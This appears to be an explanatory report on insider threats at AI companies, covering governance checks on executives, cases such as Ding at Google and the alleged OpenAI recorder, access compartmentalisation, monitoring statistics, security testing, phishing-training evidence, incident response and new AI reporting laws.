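Auditors can examine what the public can't, such as approval logs, emergency sessions and the fingerprints of the weights. But the company usually chooses and pays them, decides what they see and can ignore what they find, unless the law requires otherwise. A right to call for a review may also go unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, may request an outside review of its risk reports but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than usual. They could notice a leader's override sooner than an annual auditor would, if they can see the change log and report to someone other than the chief executive.

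Unlike auditors and the public, a board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. But boards meet only a few times a year, and a prompt change takes effect in minutes, so the board has to decide in advance which changes a leader may not make alone, and the system has to alert a director automatically when someone tries to make one alone. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found such limits weak even at leading companies. They urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' consent.

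The example company could give one reviewer a contract that only the board can end, and require that person's approval to loosen a safeguard, copy the weights or change the approval rule. This would restrain a hired chief executive fairly well, but it would do much less to restrain an owner who can replace the directors and, through them, the reviewer. With such an owner, the realistic aim is to make an override slow and impossible to hide, so that employees, customers and courts can respond to it.

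## Limiting and detecting misuse by employees and contractors

Requiring a second person's approval can stop a lone administrator from rewriting a prompt, but it doesn't stop an engineer from copying design documents he reads every day for his job, or a support worker from photographing customers' records on her screen. Both use access the company gave them. The company therefore has to limit how much information each person can access, and notice when someone accesses it without a reason.

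### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. That December, less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded the material to his own computer. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Counts of the files he took range from more than 500 to more than 1,000, and the jury heard about more than 2,000 pages.

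While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he didn't tell Google about either. Prosecutors said that while he was promoting his company in China, an intern used his identification card to make him appear to be at the office.

The March 2024 indictment explains how Google found out. Ding had copied text from company files into new documents before uploading them, which helped him avoid automatic checks. In December 2023 Google noticed a later upload, questioned him and accepted his signed statement that he had deleted the material. Weeks later it learned that he had presented himself to investors as the head of a Chinese company. Google staff searched the old network records only after learning this, and found evidence of the earlier uploads, some of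 it up to 19 months old.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, as The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding, when he copied the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, so a company can't count on the threat of a long sentence to deter its staff.

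### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, has pleaded not guilty to a charge of secretly recording conversations there. No court has ruled on the charge, and most of the public information about the case comes from prosecutors.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that it was wrapped in toilet paper and that OpenAI thought someone had installed it about two days earlier. That type of recorder sells for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and prosecutors say Alfozan, the arrested employee, had no authority to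 enter it. But his job gave him access to an internal AI tool, and he allegedly asked it where the company's leaders met.

Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, says a routine check found the recording device. OpenAI says AI then helped it identify the employee. Staff put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. That day security staff also opened a bag he had left elsewhere and found a similar recorder. Staff had found the first device five days earlier, and by the complaint's own account no camera recorded its installation, although a photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes footage from 5 October as showing him planting it.

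Prosecutors later told the court that Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, rather than two days, and had more than 160 hours of audio on his laptop. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

His lawyers say he was only an over-curious tinkerer and that the government has shown no evidence he worked for Saudi intelligence. Prosecutors have stressed his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI project, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. But in November they said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent.

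On 24 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The next day, the government asked for his return to custody, and a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December. According to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, the trial is set for 20 January 2027 and the maximum sentence is five years. The defence plans to ask for a delay.

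### Workers hired under false identities

North Korean IT workers use stolen or invented identities to get remote jobs, mainly to earn money for their government. An accomplice often keeps the employer's laptop running in a house in the United States, so that the worker's logins seem to come from there. In June 2025 the US Justice Department described one scheme that had gained access to a Californian defence contractor developing AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, someone abroad used that access to open the contractor's files, some of them export-controlled.

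KnowBe4, a security training company, hired an impostor as a software engineer for its internal AI team in 2024 and has published an unusually detailed account of what happened. The applicant went through four video interviews and passed a background check by using a real American's identity. The new laptop began loading malware as soon as it was switched on. Security software raised an alert at 9.55 p.m. on 15 July, and staff cut the machine off about 25 minutes later. New employees at KnowBe4 had very little access, and the company says it lost no data.

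KnowBe4 caught this worker quickly because he behaved like a hacker. A worker who only does the job gives no such signal, which is consistent with Mandiant's finding that the median time to discovery was 122 days.

### Coinbase's support contractors

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, announced in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support workers outside the United States to copy customers' details. The workers used the access they needed to answer customers' questions. They could see names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents, but not passwords. The criminals wanted the data to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over money.

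Coinbase told Maine's attorney general that the breach affected 69,461 people, began on 26 December 2024 and was discovered on 11 May 2025, 136 days later. The criminals demanded $20 million that day. Coinbase refused to pay and expected the breach to cost it between $180 million and $400 million. Through monitoring, it had already caught and dismissed some workers who opened records without a business reason. Reuters later reported, citing former employees of the outsourcing firm TaskUs, that a worker in India had been caught photographing her screen in January. Coinbase apparently had evidence of separate incidents for months before it understood that they were part of one campaign.

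| Case | Access used | How long | What exposed it | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Engineer's access to internal documents | Uploads over nearly a year | News of his Chinese company, then a search of old logs | Convicted of stealing trade secrets, espionage convictions overturned, appealing |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Allegedly, presence in the building and an internal AI tool | Allegedly, three weeks | A routine check of the room | Denies the charge, awaiting trial |
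| False worker, KnowBe4 | A new employee's laptop | About 25 minutes after the first alert | Malware alert | Company's own account |
| Support workers, Coinbase | Customer records needed for the job | 136 days | Monitoring in part, then a ransom demand | Company's own account |

None of the four is known to have touched model weights, and companies' defences around weights would have made little difference.

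### Why knowledge is harder to confine than weights

A company can list the servers that hold its model weights, but a training method can exist in code, in an internal document and in several researchers' memories at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. How easily an insight leaks depends on how complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product.

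Some of the most important ideas are short enough to leak easily. Participants in RAND's workshop said that something like the attention mechanism, the idea behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Suppose the example company lets each employee send one gigabyte a day out of its network. Copying two terabytes of weights would take about 2,000 days. A one-megabyte description of the training method would use a thousandth of the first day's allowance, and explaining it in conversation would use none.

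A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Some methods lose their value quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A company may therefore reasonably protect a method closely for a year and then relax those protections.

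RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, people and systems so that few employees know a whole method. The first two of its five levels are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of data, an insider-threat programme and divided networks. Levels four and five may require shielded rooms, vetting to government standards and restrictions on researchers' travel. Some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help.

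If all 400 employees at the example company can read about a new training method, one malicious employee among them can too. Restricting access to 30 people lowers the chance that the malicious employee can read it to 7.5%, assuming that person is equally likely to be anyone at the company. However, the other 370 employees then can't reuse the idea or notice a mistake in it.

### The dispute at OpenAI over open access

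Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in an investigation published by The Indian Express, that OpenAI staff had warned the company's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access to it could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

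Some of these employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. There is a reasonable argument for openness, though. AI research grew out of universities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open culture because it attracts researchers and helps them combine ideas.

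OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and does not store model weights in its main repository. It has also restricted access to sensitive research documents and now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

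The critics have the stronger argument about the past. OpenAI's later changes largely address their complaints, and in July Hacktron's researchers reached the main repository through one employee's account. But the case doesn't show that every researcher should work in a closed compartment, since Alfozan's alleged recordings came from a room that was already restricted. A sensible compromise is to leave ordinary code open and restrict the few methods a competitor would most want, with a named person who can grant a colleague access within a day.

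### Anthropic's basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic classifies insiders by their access. "Sophisticated" insiders have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights, and everyone else is "basic". The labels are misleading because they don't measure skill, so even a careless employee with the right permissions counts as sophisticated.

In May 2025, shortly before activating stronger protections for a new model, Anthropic changed its policy so that the required security standard covered only basic insiders. Its February 2026 risk report kept that limit.

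Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research criticised the change when Anthropic made it. Anthropic had presented it as minor, but outsiders couldn't tell how many employees it left out, because the company hadn't given a number or explained which systems "process" weights. Greenblatt also doubted that a company could protect itself well against criminal groups while leaving out these employees, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account.

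The second objection is stronger. If 100 of the example company's 400 employees could request access to weights, a standard that covered only basic insiders would protect the weights from the 300 people least able to take them. An intruder using one of the other 100 accounts would look like a sophisticated insider until someone noticed the intrusion. In Anthropic's favour, stating the limit lets customers and regulators plan around it, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company could work with only a few dozen people having access to the weights. Publishing the number of people with access, even as a range, would address much of the criticism with little downside.

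### Controls from hiring to departure

Vetting should establish that the person who was interviewed, the person on the identity document and the person who starts work are the same. The best way to do this is to meet in person. For a remote job, the company can compare the face on a live call with the document and have the new employee collect the laptop in person. It should also call former employers on numbers it has found itself. As KnowBe4's experience shows, a background check on someone using a stolen identity only checks the record of the identity's real owner. Even perfect vetting would probably have passed Ding, because his dealings with the Chinese start-up apparently began three years after Google hired him.

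New employees should start with almost no access and gain more as their work requires it. KnowBe4 lost no data largely because it already worked this way. Support software can let a worker open a customer's record only while that customer has a request assigned to the worker. Under this limit, a bribed worker handling 40 requests a day could have copied at most about 3,900 records over the roughly 97 working days of the Coinbase breach, so taking 69,461 would have required about 18 bribed workers. Limiting what appears on the screen matters more than blocking downloads, because a worker can get around any download block by photographing the screen with a phone.

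When someone changes jobs inside the company, their old manager should confirm that their old access has ended before the new manager grants more. This check has to include any coding agents, service accounts and keys the person controls. CISA's revised insider guide leaves out AI agents and machine accounts, so a company that relies only on the guide will miss them.

Monitoring works best when it looks for specific events that the job doesn't explain. Useful ones include:

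- uploads of company files to a personal account, including text pasted into new documents
- repeated reading of projects or records unrelated to assigned work
- a badge used in one country while its owner is logged in from another, which might have exposed Ding's absence
- questions to an internal AI assistant about people, meetings or projects the employee has no part in

The assistant should also answer only from documents that the employee could open directly. Otherwise, employees can use it to quickly bypass every compartment. Rooms where executives talk need occasional physical searches, since a recorder with its own memory card leaves nothing in the network logs. Someone also has to review related alerts together, because treating each dishonest support worker as a separate disciplinary case can hide the criminals who are paying all of them.

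Outsiders approach employees with bribes, consulting work or job offers. Employees in AI get legitimate job offers constantly, so requiring them to report every one would produce many irrelevant reports and cause resentment. A better rule is to require reports only of requests for internal information or access, and of any offer of money or gifts for either. Reporting should take a few minutes, and nobody should get into trouble for having replied to the first message. Dishonest employees won't report these approaches, but an honest colleague who turned down the same offer might, and that report can be the company's first warning.

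The company should also require staff to declare outside jobs and companies they run. Ding would probably have lied, but a false declaration gives investigators a clear reason to act before they can prove theft.

On the day someone leaves, the company disables their login, ends their open sessions, revokes their keys, shuts down their agents and collects their equipment. Former staff keep what they know, and sometimes they keep access that nobody remembered to remove. Many companies review a leaver's last 90 days of file transfers. In Ding's case, that review would have missed the main theft, because his main uploads ended about eight months before he left. For the most sensitive files, the logs should go back at least two years.

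The company should also be careful about what new employees bring with them. *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026) describes lawsuits in which each company accuses the other of benefiting from secrets taken by departing staff. OpenAI alleges that one employee moved more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts before returning to Apple after six months. Both companies deny wrongdoing, and no court has found that either stole anything. New employees can sign a promise not to bring files from a former employer, and a manager who receives such files should send them to the lawyers unread.

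### How often a flag is right

Suppose one of the example company's 400 employees is malicious. A monitoring test catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, which would be very good performance. The test has a 90% chance of flagging the malicious employee and, on average, also flags about eight honest employees (399 × 0.02 = 7.98). A flagged person therefore has about a 10% chance of being malicious (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 7.98)).

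The result depends heavily on how rare malicious employees are. If the company has one only every tenth year, a flag is correct about 1% of the time. If the company runs the test every month and each honest employee has an independent 2% chance of being flagged each time, about 86 of the 399 will be flagged at least once within a year.

Testing only the 20 production administrators cuts the false flags to fewer than one per run. But it misses anyone malicious outside that group, and it makes a flag more reliable only if administrators are more likely than others to be malicious. A second, independent source of evidence does make a flag more reliable. If a different check with the same error rates also flags the person, the chance that they are malicious rises to about 84%. Two programs that read the same download log aren't independent, because one innocent reason for a large download will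 set off both.

#### Investigating without accusing

A first flag therefore justifies a discreet check for an innocent explanation, not a suspension. At four hours per flag and $100 an hour, examining nine flags costs about $3,600, which is small compared with the damage of treating eight honest people as thieves. Two people from different departments should do the check, so that a manager with a grudge can't start or steer a case. They preserve the logs, ask what the person was working on, and close the case in writing if the answer explains the flag.

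Waiting also has risks. Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. When the flagged person can reach model weights or customers' data, the company can narrow that access for a few days and give a neutral reason, such as a routine review. It should occasionally do the same to some unflagged colleagues. Otherwise, employees will soon learn that a "routine review" means someone is under suspicion.

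#### Privacy

Staff should know which events the company records, who can read the records and when it deletes them. Telling them reveals little to a thief, who will assume that uploads are logged, and it makes the monitoring easier to defend in countries whose law requires it to be proportionate. The company should monitor only its own systems and premises. Some of the evidence against Alfozan comes from a chatbot account linked to his wife, in which someone asked about building a recorder. However useful such an account might be, an employer should leave reading it to investigators with legal authority.

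#### Nationality

US law generally forbids employers to treat staff differently because of their national origin, although export rules restrict who may do certain work. Some managers will still be tempted to watch foreign employees more closely after cases like those of Ding and Alfozan. Alfozan's lawyer has asked people not to draw conclusions from his client's nationality.

Singling out employees by nationality is also poor detection. Suppose one of a company's 400 employees is malicious, and 40 of them come from a country whose citizens are three times as likely as their colleagues to be malicious. Each of those 40 still has about a 159 in 160 chance of being honest, and a company that watched only them would have a 75% chance of missing the malicious employee. It would also have missed the worker at KnowBe4, who had an American's name and papers. Specific facts, such as an undeclared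 foreign company or an unexplained payment, are much better evidence, and a company can apply the same checks to everyone.

#### Whistleblowers

Someone preparing to report wrongdoing may behave much like a thief, collecting documents outside their own work, contacting outsiders and being visibly unhappy with management. In the United States, a 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. A company that punishes such a person as an insider threat may break the law, and it also loses a warning about the wrongdoing.

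OpenAI has been accused of retaliating against an employee for raising security concerns. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher there, wrote a memo arguing that China could infiltrate the company, and he shared it with board members after a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the memo was part of the reason, while OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information and that his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and this uncertainty is harmful because colleagues who believe Aschenbrenner will hesitate to report other weaknesses.

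The investigating team needs a lawyer who can stop it from reading an employee's messages to regulators or legal advisers, and a rule against using monitoring records to find out who made a complaint. Employees also need a way to raise concerns without going through their managers or the security team. If someone who has complained is later flagged for possible misuse, a person outside the dispute, such as an independent director, should review the evidence before the company acts on it.

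## Testing the defences and responding to a breach

A company can send test requests to check whether staff follow its written rules, and so find gaps before an attacker does. By Clorox's account, its help desk ignored the password-reset procedure several times in one day, although the procedure had been in place for seven months. A company also needs a rehearsed response to a breach, because some attacks will succeed anyway.

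### Testing a request channel safely

Testers need written permission from everyone whose staff, premises or systems the test will touch. Security testers Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn had permission from Iowa's state courts to test five locations, but they were arrested at one of them, the Dallas County Courthouse. According to Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, six officers had first told them they were free to go. The case took more than six years and ended in a settlement that paid the two men $600,000. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), in *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised.

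An AI company with an outsourced help desk could have a similar problem if only one of the two firms has agreed to the test. The authorisation letter should name the testers, the dates, the channels and two people who can confirm it at any hour. Anyone shown the letter should call those people on numbers already on file, since an impostor can forge a letter.

The plan should also set limits. *How to Integrate Social Engineering into an Information Security Assessment* recommends specifying whom the testers will approach, when, where and with what kind of persuasion, and checking the plan against laws and contracts. NetSPI's *I'm Just Asking Questions* describes a test in which a security firm's staff posed as a reporter. When an executive's response involved outside firms that had not agreed to take part, the testers told their client and shut down the phishing session to avoid capturing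 those firms' passwords.

Testers can make a realistic request without causing harm. The example company could create an account that looks like an administrator's in the staff directory but has no access to anything, and have testers ask the help desk to reset it. If the worker agrees, the testers record the result and stop. To test the legal-request channel, the company should work with a police force that has agreed to help, because impersonating an officer may be a crime.

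*Don't include social engineering in penetration tests* argues against deceiving staff at all. It proposes having one consenting employee play the victim, then seeing what an intruder could do from that person's account. This exercise is a better way to learn what an account can access and how quickly anyone notices the intrusion. It can't show whether a help-desk worker makes the required call-back, so the company still needs some deceptive test calls.

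Organisations should not punish staff for failing a test. A worker who fears punishment has a reason to hide a real mistake, and the delay may do more damage than the mistake. Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) warns that surprise tests make employees feel tricked and flood security teams with needless reports. Google prefers announced drills in which staff practise reporting. Announced drills work for email, but a help desk that knows which call is the test will handle it better than usual. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff that test calls happen throughout the year without giving dates, and to report results by procedure instead of by employee.

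The company should measure four things:

| Measure | How to get it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful grants | Share of false requests that staff approve | Stories that are too easy to see through |
| Honest requests refused | Share of genuine requests that staff turn away, including some from volunteers | Employees who give up without complaining |
| Time to report | From the false request to the first warning to the security team | Workers who refuse the request but tell nobody |
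| Time to revoke | From that warning until the last session and key stop working | Stopping the clock when someone closes the ticket |

Tests should measure wrongful refusals alongside wrongful grants, because a help desk that refuses everybody never makes a wrongful grant. The difficulty of the test also has to stay constant from year to year. One lesson of *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (Dameff, 2025) is that whoever controls the fake messages controls the failure rate, so a security team could appear to improve just by choosing stories that are easier to spot.

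### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers make 30 calls and the help desk correctly refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p and the calls are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^30. A help desk that fails one call in ten would get this result about 4% of the time. The highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is 9.5%, the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%. Dividing three by the number of calls gives a good approximation, in this case 10%.

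| Calls, with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

The earlier cost comparison assumed that an out-of-band check and a manager's confirmation let through 2% of impostors. To support that figure, the example company would need 149 test calls without a failure. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300, or 473 if one impostor got through. The testers should set the number of calls in advance so that they aren't tempted to stop while the results look good.

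Three hundred calls a year is about six a week, on top of 50 real requests. If each call takes 40 minutes of combined staff time at $100 an hour, the programme costs $20,000 a year.

It is easier to make many test calls than to make them independent. If one worker in ten always skips the check, 30 calls to the other nine will never reveal it. The calls should cover every worker and shift, use different voices and stories, and be spaced far enough apart that colleagues don't warn each other. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of call the testers tried, and a real attacker may try another.

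Rules enforced by software need far fewer tests. If the login system refuses every phone reset of an administrator's account, the company can try each type of reset once through each tool, then repeat the tests whenever the software or its settings change.

### Does training make staff harder to deceive?

Most of the evidence concerns phishing emails, which researchers can send to thousands of people at once. In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a static page or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the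 email that had just fooled them.

Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). The average click rate across the ten emails fell by 1.7 percentage points, from just under 14% to 12%. The choice of email affected click rates far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake Outlook password notice, but 31% clicked on a message about a supposed change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of the staff clicked at least once.

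The effect was small partly because more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Annual security courses did no better, with no detectable difference between employees who had taken one recently and those who had not.

Other trials also give little support to training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees, in which half of those who clicked saw a training page. In the trained half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), found that rewards didn't help and that training could make employees overconfident. Ho and colleagues note that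 training slightly improved results in that study, but so did emails that merely warned of consequences.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found that training had no significant effect on clicks or reports among 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm. But the untrained group had only 462 people. If about 10% of them clicked, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly three percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as San Diego's.

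Some researchers have found much larger effects. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies with the same owner. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% to 4.2% within six months.

Making the course compulsory may have helped, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. Failure rates for individual emails ranged from zero to 36%, so a change in the mix of emails could explain part of the fall in failures. Tóth and colleagues also stress that about 70% of those who failed once never failed again. But at the study's overall failure rate of 5.1%, a person with five emails left would have a 77% chance of passing them all even if they had learned nothing.

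*Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists many earlier experiments that found gains, often with a few hundred participants or fewer. Ho and colleagues point out that laboratory volunteers may spend several minutes on material that busy employees close immediately.

Repeat clicking also depends partly on the employee. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing simulations at a university. Staff who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but a click and the lesson that followed it also seem to have made the next click 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely. Lessons that explicitly encouraged reporting largely removed this effect.

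Even the more optimistic results don't justify relying on vigilance. Suppose an attacker emails all 20 of the example company's administrators and each decides independently. Training lowers the chance that at least one falls for the email from 83% to 58% using Tóth and colleagues' figures, and from 95% to 92% using San Diego's. Phishing-resistant login would protect the company better, since it can still block the attacker after an administrator has clicked.

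Vigilance is more useful for alerting the company to an attack. Staff in Hydari and colleagues' data reported 5.6% of the emails, which would give the example company about 22 reports if all 400 employees received the same message. A telephone impostor speaks to one worker at a time, so there may be no second person to raise the alarm. In the last round of test calls in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), 20 of 60 participants gave sensitive information to an AI caller. Help-desk training should therefore focus on practising the procedure and reporting suspicious calls.

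### When an administrator's account is suspected

Suppose the login system flags an administrator's account at two in the morning because of an unfamiliar device. The person on call should suspend the account without waiting for proof of a breach, because suspending one account for an hour causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. The steps below start with the actions that stop further damage.

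1. End sessions. Staff disable the login first, so the intruder can't simply log in again. They then end sessions in the central login system and in every application that keeps its own, and remove recently added devices. A colleague phones the owner on a number already on file to ask whether the login was theirs.

2. Revoke keys. This includes keys the account created for other people or programs, as well as the credentials of any connected coding agent.

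3. Freeze changes. Nobody in the company can edit prompts, loosen safeguards, issue ordinary new keys or grant roles, because the intruder may control a second account. Restoring an approved version remains possible, as does replacing a key that a live service needs. The freeze holds up honest work, so the person in charge should review it every few hours.

4. Preserve logs. Staff copy records from the login system, repository, network and model provider to storage that production administrators can't alter. A second responder can start this during step 1, but containment shouldn't wait for it. Suspect computers should come off the network but stay switched on, since turning them off destroys evidence in memory.

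5. Compare the live prompt and safeguards with the approved versions. The comparison should include filter settings, monitoring, the approval rule and the list of administrators. If a harmful change is reaching users, staff reverse it immediately.

6. Check for copied data. Investigators look at what the account opened and exported, and how much data left the network. They search back well before the first alert, since the intruder may have arrived earlier. If the logs can't rule out copying, the company should assume it happened and replace any exposed credentials.

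7. Notify. Customers, suppliers and insurers may need to act, and regulators may have deadlines that began when the company first had good reason to believe there was an incident. Staff should therefore record times from the first alert. An early notice can give the known facts and say that the investigation continues.

8. Restore. The account's owner goes through the full recovery checks and at first gets reduced powers. The company lifts the freeze in stages and watches the account closely for several weeks.

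The first three steps should take minutes. A rehearsal with a test account will show whether they do, and whether the person on call has permission to carry them out.

#### When the suspect can watch the response

An administrator under suspicion may be able to read the security team's messages, see log searches and notice when a colleague loses access. Ending one of their sessions could prompt them to delete records, use a hidden key or copy what they can. An outsider controlling an administrator's account may see the same things, so responders should never discuss either case in the company's ordinary chat or ticket system.

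If there is no sign of immediate harm, the order changes. A small group talks in person or by phone, and someone the suspect can't monitor quietly preserves the logs first. The group then lists every way the suspect can get in, including through keys, agents, service accounts and emergency access. Several people revoke all of this access at the same moment and freeze changes. The remaining steps are the same, but the suspect learns of the investigation only after losing access.

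The preparation is worthwhile because a hurried search tends to miss something. If a suspect has five credentials and responders have an independent 10% chance of missing each one, there is a 41% chance that at least one remains active. A careful search that lowers the chance of missing each credential to 2% reduces this to about 10%.

But waiting is dangerous if the suspect is already copying weights or loosening safeguards. The company should then cut access at once, even though it may lose evidence. In either case, it needs at least two people who can remove any administrator without that administrator's help, and an outside firm or independent director to call if the suspect runs the security team.

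### What the company must report or have audited

Most of the new AI rules concern large developers and the gravest harms. The table gives the main duties as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Start | Incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | None required |
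| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027 for most duties | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Underlying legal duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Within 5 days for a serious security breach; 2 to 15 days for other serious incidents | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions; no yearly compliance audit |
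| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | None with a fixed deadline | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

California's law treats unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or modification, as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A developer could therefore have its most valuable model stolen without having to report the theft under that heading. The other main triggers are harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone (Mayer Brown, 2025). The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), though the state will publish summaries from 2027.

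The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's deadline and start date. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and also requires them to publish safety frameworks.

Illinois requires developers above the same revenue threshold to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the other two states have no equivalent requirement. The audit report must explain each departure from the law. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer's safety framework must cover the security of model weights and its response to incidents, so an auditor should at least examine those plans.

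It is less clear when Illinois requires a report about weights. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to weights as reportable and mentions no injury requirement. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the core duties substantially the same as California's, and seems to say that incident reporting starts in 2028. Before an incident occurs, a developer should have its lawyers settle whether a report requires injury and when the duty begins, and should plan for the earlier date.

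The EU code covers the threats described here more closely. It classes the theft of weights as a serious security breach even if nobody is hurt, and its measures include protecting weights from insiders. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. By 31 December, they are to form internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, by which date the companies also aim to have independent board committees review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026)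 points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

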